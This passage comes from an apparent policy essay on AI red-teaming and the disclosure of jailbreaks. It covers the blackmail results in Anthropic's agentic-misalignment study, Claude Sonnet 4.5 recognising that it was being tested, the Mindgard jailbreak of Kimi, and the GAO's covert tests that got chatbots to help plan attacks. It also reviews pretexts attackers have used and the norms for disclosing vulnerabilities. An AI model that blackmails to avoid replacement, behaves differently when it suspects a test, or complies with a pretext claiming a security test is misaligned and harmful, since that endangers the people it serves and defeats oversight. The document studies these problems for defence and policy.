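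Critics said that Anthropic had staged the scenario for effect. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, argued that the public story left out how much work the experimenters had done to produce this behavior. The criticism has some merit, because a real inbox rarely puts the threat, the secret and the opportunity side by side, and *Agentic Misalignment* concedes that its prompts did.

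However, one result in the same study suggests that the model was not just playing a part in an obvious drama. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. If it had been playing a part, you would expect the reverse. This evidence depends on the model's statements, which may not reflect what produced its behavior.

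The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models for dangerous behavior, made a broader criticism in July. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compare research on "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that a developer didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Many of those researchers believed their animals were forming sentences. Then Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs imitated what his teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers studying scheming similarly rely on striking anecdotes, often lack a control condition or a clear hypothesis, and describe models in words like "wants" and "pretends" that assume what the experiment should establish.

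They leave open whether models can scheme and ask for experiments that could provide evidence either way, for example by changing one element of a scenario at a time. *Agentic Misalignment* had partly done this by varying whether the model faced replacement and whether its goals conflicted with the company's. But its percentages come from a handful of fictional office scenarios, and nobody knows how to convert them into a risk for a real office.

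Anthropic kept using tests of this kind. Its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported far less misbehavior in them. It also reported that the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

### Do companies pay for publishing their own failures?

Most headlines about blackmail named Claude, even though the June study found similar rates in models whose makers had published nothing comparable. The same thing happened with another finding in the May system card. In tests that gave the model wide powers and told it to act boldly, it sometimes reported its users' apparent wrongdoing to the authorities or the press. People online accused Anthropic of selling a product that spied on its customers. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, deleted a post about the finding because readers were taking it out of context. The programmer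 Theo Browne then built a public test of the behavior and saw it in other companies' models too.

A company watching this might conclude that it should test less or publish less. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to have a similar effect, but bad press comes sooner and doesn't depend on a court.

There is only weak evidence that bad publicity has taught companies to disclose less about unsafe behavior, though nobody can count the reports that a company decided not to write. A month after the first headlines about its model attempting blackmail, Anthropic published a larger study of the behavior, and in August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models. Some companies skimped on safety reports that year, but for other reasons. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April, before the blackmail headlines, and said the model wasn't advanced enough to need one.

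A developer that markets itself as careful may also benefit from publishing an alarming result, particularly if it favors regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to get rules that would suit it. He was responding to an essay by one of its founders rather than to the blackmail test, but the suspicion applies to both. The suspicion doesn't establish whether the result is true, but skeptics can run the June study themselves because Anthropic published the code.

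### Mindgard and Moonshot, 2026

Mindgard, a British firm that tests the security of AI systems, reported that it had jailbroken two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot in July 2026. The models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, then gave advice on biological weapons and assassinations, according to bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which relays BBC reporting. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that a jailbroken Kimi would recommend other harmful topics unprompted. Mindgard had not shown that any of the advice would work, as Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică* notes, and claimed only that the safeguards should have prevented the conversation.

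Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27, wrote again a week later, and published a blog post on September 12. Mindgard says it heard from Moonshot only after the BBC asked the company for comment. Moonshot then began an internal review and said it welcomed outside scrutiny. It also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal testing.

That may well be true, and it doesn't contradict Mindgard's finding. A model can refuse 99 of 100 blunt requests and still comply with someone who knows how to ask. To answer the finding, Moonshot would have to report how often its models refuse people who are trying to get past the safeguards. The weakness is also harder to repair than most because Kimi is an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own machines. Moonshot can improve the next version but can't recall the copies people already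 have.

Moonshot changed its next version, though perhaps not in response to Mindgard's findings. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training. Mindgard had warned that hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to launch attacks, so the change is relevant to part of its findings. But Moonshot said it made the change because it did not want its open models to extend what AI can do in hacking. China had also proposed export controls on such tools the week before. Moonshot's announcement described no similar change for biology.

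### The covert government tests, 2026

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. It dated its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, October 16 and released it on November 18. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

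GAO investigators posed as ordinary users. They randomly assigned two chatbots to help plan a bombing and two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid, and got past the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The chatbots supplied targets, timing and methods. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a bomb squad commander had confirmed the explosives would detonate.

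AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reported that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another missed high walls around the target. GAO judged the plans "largely viable", but it had assessed whether the information could help a planner, not whether an attack would succeed.

All four companies replied in writing, and none denied that the safeguards had failed. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester who lies about the purpose of a request can get harmful content. It said that it could not verify the results and, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, asked for more detail so that it could reproduce them. It also objected that GAO had not measured uplift by comparing what a person could do with and without a chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and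 Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. It also agreed that it had run too few trials to produce statistics or rank the companies.

OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). It conceded that three fell short of its policies, but complained that GAO's report didn't make clear which details had come from ChatGPT and which from the investigators. The investigators had indeed filled in the plans from outside sources and their own experience. But if only three responses broke OpenAI's policies, any other useful information they got from ChatGPT came from answers those policies allowed. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model often can't detect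 misuse from the request alone.

Walsh said a company he didn't name had sorted more than 300 of the prompts and found that a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals, and others steered him toward something less harmful. He thought the company was almost showing off. The investigators still got what they wanted, and someone planning an attack wouldn't be deterred by two hundred useless answers if the rest were enough.

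Google said it expects users to obey its policy against generating dangerous content. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said that GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company treats as lower risk than free or foreign ones. This explains the result but doesn't excuse it, because GAO was simulating attacks on American cities, and an attacker living in one could presumably buy a subscription.

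Every company also said that its products had improved since the spring. OpenAI told ABC News that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI also reported that its newer GPT-6 Astra generally refused more when the company replayed the requests, but nobody outside OpenAI has verified this. GAO tested what the public was using at the time. A developer that replaces its models every few months can say of any audit that it tested an older version, because the audit will always take longer than that.

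### "The test was unrealistic"

How realistic a test needs to be depends on what the tester claims. If ordinary users may run into the harm by accident, a company that calls the test unrealistic should publish figures on how often the harm occurs and let an outsider check them. Microsoft and Meta each offered a figure, but neither had it independently checked. Microsoft's figure at least addressed the long conversations the company blamed, while Meta's figure contradicted the company's claim.

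Figures about ordinary users prove little about deliberate misuse, because attackers aren't ordinary users. A company needs to show either that getting past its safeguards takes more time or skill than an attacker is likely to have, or that he could do as well without the model. Anthropic's objection to GAO meets this standard in part. GAO didn't compare what an attacker could do with and without the chatbots, so its tests can't support the claim, repeated by Cybernews, that they did in hours what would normally take weeks or months. GAO's finding that four sets of safeguards failed doesn't depend on such a comparison.

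The objection is strongest against treating the 84% in the blackmail test as a forecast of what Claude would do in an office. The people who ran the test had already said it was contrived. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that the model was capable of blackmail without being asked.

### "The test broke the rules"

To object convincingly that a tester broke its rules, a company should name the rule, show that the tester broke it, and explain why that makes the finding less credible. OpenAI named its terms of use in the Times case and may be right that the prompts violated them. If GAO's investigators did what the report describes, they must have broken Google's policy too, but Google did not pursue the objection.

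No company in these cases showed that a tester's rule-breaking made the findings invalid, and it's hard to see how one could. People who want to misuse a chatbot won't follow its terms of service, so a test that did wouldn't show how the chatbot responds to them. Breaking the rules may still justify suspending a tester's account, and OpenAI has also cited misuse in its defense against a lawsuit by Adam Raine's family over his suicide. But those disputes are about what people may do and who must pay, and they don't change how the chatbot answered.

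### "The publication was unfair"

A publication can be unfair to a company if the tester gave no warning or released working details, or if it left out facts that would change a reader's mind.

Jones spent three months on private reports and letters before he went to CNBC. Mindgard waited nearly seven weeks, and Garraghan said that it had withheld the essential details of its method. ynet's *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת* says that Moonshot still criticized the decision to publish. The other two accounts of the BBC's reporting mention no such criticism, so Moonshot may never have made it. If it did, its position was weak because it had left two emails unanswered. GAO withheld its prompts, did not disclose which chatbot had produced which plan, and printed the companies' letters. Walsh told Cybernews that the agency still had a "rigorous internal debate" about releasing anything, and decided that staying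 silent would mean ignoring the problem.

Anthropic can fairly complain about some of the coverage of its blackmail test, since someone who read only a headline could easily think that Claude had threatened a real engineer. That complaint is against the press, because Anthropic's own report had described the setup. The objection that testers publish without telling the company first best fits Liu and von Hagen, who apparently gave Microsoft no notice before publishing its hidden instructions. Microsoft responded by confirming that the text was real.

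## Does publishing a way past safeguards lead to misuse?

Mindgard withheld the essential details of its method, and GAO withheld its prompts. These precautions make sense only if someone would otherwise have copied what they left out. In the invented case, a stranger did copy Dana's post, but one example doesn't show how often that happens, or whether he would have found another way if she hadn't published it.

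A publication's effect on misuse is the difference between how much misuse happens with it and how much would have happened without it. Suppose 50 people use Dana's method to do harm in the month after she posts it. If 30 of them would have gotten the same help some other way, her post added 20. If Halden also reads the post and closes the gap, stopping 10 people who had been exploiting it privately, the net increase is 10. If the repair had stopped 40 such people instead, the post would have reduced misuse by 20, even though 50 people misused her method.

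Nobody has published all of these numbers for a real jailbreak. Researchers can more easily count how many jailbreaks circulate and how often they work, but those counts don't show whether publishing one leads to misuse. A jailbreak that succeeds in every test may never reach anyone who wants to do harm, and a criminal who does find it may already have had others.

### Jailbreaks in circulation

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks from 803 accounts. Most accounts shared only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Five jailbreaks succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days.

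In 2023, anyone who wanted a jailbreak could find one in users' posts. The researchers did not trace these jailbreaks back to academic papers, and they could not observe what people did with them. They measured success rates with their own test questions, and the six models they tested most often complied with requests for political lobbying and legal opinions. A chatbot that writes a lobbyist's letter against its developer's rules counts as jailbroken, even though no one is physically hurt.

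Shen and colleagues also put their collection online. They acknowledged that doing so might worry people, but thought raising awareness was more important because it would help developers build stronger safeguards. They may be right, but we can't tell from their data whether the release increased misuse.

### Where attackers got their methods

Google has the most direct evidence that attackers reuse public jailbreaks. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), a Google report, describes how state-backed groups and propagandists used its Gemini chatbot. Computer Weekly reported that Google saw a "handful" of cases in which attackers tried publicly known jailbreaks, including one in which a state-backed group copied public prompts into Gemini. These attempts took little effort and achieved little, according to Android Authority. The jailbreaks could have come from forums or research papers,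 so the link to research is possible but unproven. Google could count only the attempts it noticed, and successful ones may have been harder to notice.

The best-known attack of 2025 has no known connection to a published jailbreak. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company detected in mid-September and later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, puts the number of targets at about 30 and Claude's share of the work at 80 to 90%. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Spies can think of lying about who they are without reading a research paper, and hobbyists had been trying role-play on chatbots since 2022.

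Anthropic itself then told the public about this pretext. In spring 2026, researchers at the security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a network if they said, in a few plain sentences, that they were testing it. They informed Anthropic, but weeks later the loophole was still open, The Indian Express reported. If new attackers learned the pretext from Anthropic's announcement, only Anthropic could look for them in its records.

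Anthropic has studied those records for other purposes. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. They had selected accounts with enough detail to classify, and they concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. The standard catalog of hacking techniques they used to classify the accounts covers what an attacker does to a victim's network, but not how the attacker got an AI model to help. So the rise could be due to published jailbreaks, better models, or attackers who have had more practice.

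Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that the company considers most notable, rather than typical ones. The attackers include a Russian espionage group and criminals who steal data and demand payment. Several used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude. One relied entirely on stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political groups. A stolen key makes an attacker look like a paying customer, which helps him avoid detection without a jailbreak. Anthropic traced none of these hacking campaigns to a published jailbreak.

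OpenAI's reports suggest that much misuse needs no jailbreak. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that attackers mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. The influence accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked for social media posts, code to automate logins, and help sorting lists of usernames. Even when a model refuses, the attacker may have alternatives. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

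Terrorist groups have reportedly learned to jailbreak AI chatbots through training. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISIS has offered training in jailbreaking since 2023 and taught Boko Haram's commanders how to get past safety filters. According to ADF Magazine, Juelich found that members had gotten past "some safeguards" and that AI had helped them plan attacks and design explosives. One method was to present dangerous requests as legitimate projects, according to Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*.

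That resembles the spies' pretext, but it isn't clear from the accounts of the study whether the trainers read about it, were taught it, or worked it out for themselves. The interviewees had left the movement by the time Juelich spoke to them in 2025 and 2026, so they can tell us little about the newest models. But her finding weakens one argument for secrecy. In HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich describes trained groups that "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". Such a group can pass around a jailbreak that no researcher ever published, though it can also soon add a published one to its training.

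Criminals also share jailbreaks with each other. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes a forum member who shared a complete jailbreak file with a demonstration and explanatory notes. This is weak evidence of misuse, because ZeroFox sells security services and the claim that the jailbreak worked came from the forum member. It is better evidence that criminals would still have jailbreaks to copy if researchers published none.

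### How much a model's help adds

Even a person who could not have jailbroken a model without a publication may gain little from doing so. In the strongest experiment on this point, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly gave about half of them internet access and chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and gave the others only internet access. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, everyone worked alone on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

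The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, though chance could explain that gap. Participants with chatbots also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean chatbots reduced the chance of success, to 2.62 times. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

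Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed. They calculated that, at the success rate they saw, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if the chatbots had doubled the odds of success.

Nobody in the trial used a published jailbreak, but the models ran without their safety classifiers. The result is therefore a rough guide to what a novice could have gained by getting past those classifiers in mid-2025, which was probably not much. Applying that estimate to the models of late 2026 would be a mistake. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, since newer models, better tools or more skilled users could change it. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three developers.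 The funders had no authority over the trial's design.

AI seems to help more with hacking than with laboratory work, because a model can do the hacker's work on a computer, whereas someone in a laboratory still has to keep cells alive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. Anthropic's 2026 cases include lone operators running campaigns that, in the company's judgment, would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. These are the developer's own estimates, and there is no comparison group of criminals working without Claude. Still, a novice who sells working ransomware has gotten further than most of the novices in the laboratory.

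### Evidence from software flaws

Computer security researchers have studied publication for longer and have better data. One reason to publish a flaw is to force the vendor, the company that makes the software, to repair it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested this with records of flaws from the early 2000s. The records came from the website SecurityFocus and from CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates vulnerability reports. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet repaired a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair if the flaw was public.

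That result favors publishers like Dana, but it concerns repairs, not attacks. The study was also observational, so flaws that became public early may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Vendors two decades ago were also less used to receiving reports than large software companies are now.

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had typically gone on for about ten months before disclosure. Afterward, their number grew by up to 100,000 times. This counts against Hobbs's claim that rogues already know, because although some did, publication brought in many more. Part of the growth was possible because users are slow to install fixes, so many computers remain vulnerable after the vendor has released one.

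Serious attackers read what security researchers publish. One of the data thieves in Anthropic's 2026 cases appeared to collect bug bounty submissions to learn about his targets. A Chinese-speaking espionage group had Claude look up earlier demonstrations of exploits while it searched for new flaws. This material concerned ordinary software rather than AI safeguards.

Keeping a flaw secret protects people less if someone else will soon find it. Two studies from 2017 gave different estimates of how often that happens. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the research organization RAND, examined more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the vendors, obtained from a private group that had collected them. It estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, looked for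 duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, the Android operating system and a widely used encryption library. It estimated that 15 to 20% of the flaws were found independently by at least two people within a year.

The studies probably differ because they counted different things. A group that builds exploits for long use has reason to choose flaws that others will miss, and RAND could not see rediscoveries that the finders kept secret. Public bug reports probably include more flaws that are easy to find, and the people who file them are not representative of criminals. In both estimates, at least 80% of flaws had no known second finder after a year, so the excuse that somebody else would have found the flaw is usually weak for ordinary software.

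This argument may be stronger for jailbreaks, because an attacker doesn't need to rediscover Dana's method if another method gets him the same recipe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them, in earlier research, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Even if nobody rediscovered a particular jailbreak, an attacker would have many chances to find another.

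### When publication helps defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing knowledge that people could misuse helps defenders more than attackers. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed the release of GPT-2, an early text generator, and both sides of the argument over the delay were borrowing ideas from software security.

For attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether they would have gotten the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. Publication most helps attackers who can use a method but couldn't have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The size of the zone depends on what the publisher includes. An abstract description of a weakness in Halden's training helps only a few skilled people, while wording that works when pasted helps anyone who couldn't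 have written it.

Defenders benefit from publication if they didn't already know about the problem, if more people start working on it, and if a good repair exists that can reach everyone who needs it. Ordinary software often meets these conditions, because a programmer can usually write a repair within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. Fixing it would have required new locks in each building.

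They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do net harm more often than publishing software flaws, mainly because AI misuse tends to exploit society rather than code. If criminals can fake a chief executive's voice over the phone, no software update can stop people from trusting familiar voices. That argument fits a new voice generator better than a jailbreak, which exploits a particular product that its company maintains. But it does apply to what the jailbroken model produces, since Halden can block Dana's wording but can't make its neighbors resistant to a gas made with the model's help.

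Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. They would have researchers ask what rule they want the whole field to follow, rather than consider each decision alone. Otherwise every researcher could use someone else's likely publication as an excuse, as Dana and the other hobbyist could when they posted on the same night.

### Hosted and released models

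A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or another company controls, so a repair reaches every customer at once. In that respect, the case for publishing flaws is even stronger for hosted models than for ordinary software, because customers can't prolong attacks by updating late, as users did in Bilge and Dumitraș's data.

This assumes that the developer can fix the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some techniques block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Shen and colleagues found that after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks in their collection worked less than a tenth of the time. But when the researchers changed 10% of the words in the most effective ones, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. Defenses have improved since then, but the finding is still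 a reason to ask whether a developer has fixed the weakness or only blocked the wording.

A company's repair also protects only its own models. If Dana's method works on a competitor's chatbot too, her post helps people attack that chatbot until the competitor fixes it, and she may not have thought to tell them. How long she should wait before publishing and whom she should tell depend on the rules for an embargo.

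Publication has much less defensive value for an open-weight model like Kimi, because fixing the next version doesn't fix the copies people already have. By Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions, this looks like the master-key case, except that the person who has the copy is often the one who wants to misuse it.

Yet publication may not help attackers much either, because they have easier options. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, can change them to remove its safeguards. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the Times that you could now do this from your phone. Some models hardly need changing, such as Dolly, an early open model that complied with about 86% of forbidden requests without any jailbreak when Shen and colleagues tested it. When safeguards are that easy to remove, the developer's decision to release the weights probably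 affects misuse more than a tester's decision to publish.

People who use an open model through someone else's service, perhaps because their own computer isn't powerful enough, are an exception. They can't alter the weights, so a jailbreak may be their easiest way past the safeguards. The company running the service can add filters and watch for misuse, and it has the greatest need to know about the weakness.

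### Current models and the missing data

Publishing another jailbreak for the hosted models that FAR.AI found cheap to jailbreak probably adds little misuse, since a determined person can already find or buy one. The risk is greater with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which FAR.AI found far more expensive to break. Publishing a working universal jailbreak for either model would give it to many people who could not have developed or paid for one themselves. If it enabled serious hacking, attackers could do a lot of harm in the days before the developer fixed it.

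Anthropic reported no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026, apart from one case of a competitor trying to copy a model's abilities. This may mean that the safeguards worked, that few attackers had access, or that the company missed some misuse, so it isn't evidence that publishing a jailbreak for these models would be safe.

For hosted models, developers hold most of the data needed to answer this question. They could count the accounts that used a jailbreak before and after its publication, and compare those counts with the counts for similar jailbreaks that researchers had reported privately. A shared severity scale would help them choose fair comparisons. They could also report how often banned users had copied the wording of public jailbreaks, and how often different people submit the same jailbreak to a bug bounty, which would give a rediscovery rate. They could release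 these figures without publishing the jailbreaks.

Measuring uplift requires new trials with current models. These trials would need to be larger than the one by Hong and colleagues, and to give some participants models with the ordinary safeguards and others models with none. Hacking trials would be cheaper, because participants could attack practice networks instead of spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

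Comparable records may never exist for released models, because a person who runs one at home leaves no log with the developer. Researchers would have to rely on police investigations and interviews like Juelich's, and ask former attackers where they learned what they knew.

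## How does the manner of disclosure change the researcher's responsibility?

Dana posted her method the evening she found it. If she had first emailed Halden and given it a publication date, she would have followed a custom that software companies and security researchers worked out over more than a decade of arguing.

### From secrecy to deadlines

In the 1980s, people who found a flaw in a program usually told the vendor, if they told anyone, and waited. CERT/CC, the American coordination center, opened in 1988 and passed reports to vendors, keeping the details private until a repair existed. Vendors had little reason to hurry, because the customers at risk didn't know about the flaws. From 1993, the Bugtraq mailing list gave frustrated researchers somewhere to post the full details of flaws, and many of them believed that vendors acted only when embarrassed.

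In October 2000, CERT/CC changed its policy and told Bugtraq's readers that it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the vendor had a repair ready (CERT/CC, 2000). Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, found even that too slow. He told Government Technology that waiting for a vendor "just plays into the hands of the bad guys", who don't need 45 days. CERT/CC argues in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that large organizations already find 45 days a tough deadline, so a shorter one wouldn't help. It may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the repair means changing a technical standard.

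Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to repair a flaw. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade, but many repairs took more than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). Now, if the vendor meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days for users to install the repair before publishing the details. If the vendor misses it, the team publishes anyway, after a grace period of up to 14 days if the repair is nearly finished.

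By the team's own count, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of more than 2,100 flaws by July 2025. The team acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying work on other people's reports.

Project Zero also argues that publishing the few unrepaired flaws barely helps attackers. Its reports usually describe one step of an attack, and a criminal would have to build the rest. That argument doesn't apply to Dana's post, because a reader only has to paste her wording. She has the same reason as Project Zero to set a deadline, but she has to be more careful about what she publishes when it passes.

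Ninety days may not be the right period for a chatbot either. Halden doesn't have to wait for customers to install a fix, so a few weeks may be enough if a new filter solves the problem. Retraining the model could take longer.

### Five ways to handle a finding

If Dana had told nobody, the stranger could not have copied her post, and Halden would have had no bad press. But the chatbot would have kept giving the recipe to anyone who found the same gap. Dana didn't create the gap, so she would be responsible only for failing to warn anyone. That failure is hard to excuse when one email might prevent a poisoning. If she had stayed quiet because of an NDA with Halden, the company would at least have known about the problem.

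A private report without a deadline lets Halden fix the problem before more people learn of it, but Halden may do nothing while schools go on believing its promises. Dana is responsible for sending the report to somebody who can act on it and for describing the problem well enough for them to reproduce it. After that, Halden can't claim it didn't know, and it bears most of the blame for any delay. Dana still has some responsibility, because if six months pass without an answer and the chatbot still gives her the recipe, she has to decide again whether to stay silent.

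A deadline makes Halden less likely to neglect the problem for long, but it creates a risk that Dana will publish before Halden has finished a repair, or that Halden will rush out one that blocks only her wording. Halden is responsible for how it uses the time, while Dana is responsible for allowing a reasonable amount of it and for what she releases at the end. She can't say that the deadline forced her to publish, since she set it and could extend it. Project Zero, for example, has allowed 10 exceptions to its deadlines in about 2,100 cases.

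Dana could also publish a summary, telling people that the chatbot gives out recipes for poison but not how she got one. A school could then stop using the chatbot, and Halden would come under pressure to act. But Halden may deny the problem until independent experts confirm it, and a skilled reader may work out the method from her hints. She would be responsible for the summary's accuracy and for how much it reveals about her method.

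Project Zero has been testing very short public summaries. Willis (2025), a member of the team, announced that it would publish one within about a week of reporting each flaw, giving the deadline but not describing the flaw. The team thinks attackers gain nothing useful from this, because all complex software has flaws. Attackers also gain nothing useful from a note saying that somebody has jailbroken a chatbot.

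Publishing the full method proves the flaw most convincingly and lets other developers and researchers check for the same problem. It also gives the method to people who could not have found it, and Dana is responsible for their misuse as far as she could have foreseen it. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to accept that risk. *GitInject* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI tools used in software development, released working attacks after notifying GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and waiting for an agreed period. It argues that project maintainers could apply the countermeasures immediately and with little effort. *Nothing Breaks* (2026), a paper on AI agent security, argues that withholding its attack material would stop others from verifying the result but hardly slow an attacker, who could easily reconstruct the material.

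Only Halden can repair its chatbot, so Dana's only remaining argument is that attackers would easily have reconstructed her method. She can use that argument only if the method was that simple.

The researcher could disclose in stages, first reporting privately, then publishing a summary if Halden stalls, and releasing the details once the repair is in place.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. If Dana publishes her method at once, people misuse it twice a day until Halden fixes the gap five days later. If she reports it privately and Halden acts, the repair takes 30 days. There is a 10% chance that attackers have the method during that time, and if they do, they misuse it once every two days.

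If Halden ignores her for a year, attackers have a 50% chance of getting the method, and on average they have 180 days to use it. If she publishes after 90 days of being ignored, attackers have a 15% chance of getting it before then, and on average they have 45 days to use it. Her publication then adds the same 10 misuses as before.

| What happens | Calculation | Expected misuses |
|---|---|---|
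| Dana publishes at once | 2 a day × 5 days | 10 |
| She reports privately and Halden acts | 10% × 30 days × 0.5 a day | 1.5 |
| She reports privately and Halden ignores her for a year | 50% × 180 days × 0.5 a day | 45 |
| She sets a 90-day deadline, Halden ignores her, and she publishes | 15% × 45 days × 0.5 a day, plus 10 | about 13.4 |

Dana doesn't know whether Halden will act. If *p* is the chance that it ignores her, a private report leads to 1.5 × (1 − *p*) + 45 × *p* misuses on average. That equals the 10 misuses expected from immediate publication when *p* is 8.5 ÷ 43.5, or about 20%. So a private report is better unless Halden is more likely than that to ignore her.

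With a deadline, an ignored report leads to about 13.4 misuses instead of 45, and the threshold rises to 8.5 ÷ 11.9, or about 72%. Immediate publication is then the better choice only if Dana is fairly sure that Halden will ignore her. This is true even if the deadline doesn't make Halden act faster. If it does, as Project Zero says happened with software vendors, the case for a deadline is even stronger.

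Both thresholds depend on Halden fixing the gap within five days of publication. If Halden never fixes it, two misuses a day add up to 730 in a year, and Dana would do less harm by reporting privately, even if she were certain that nobody would read her email. Publishing at the 90-day deadline would also do more harm than staying quiet. It would cause 550 misuses over the rest of the year, while continued silence would have kept the year's total at 45. With these numbers, publishing at the deadline is better than staying quiet only if Halden fixes the gap within about three weeks.

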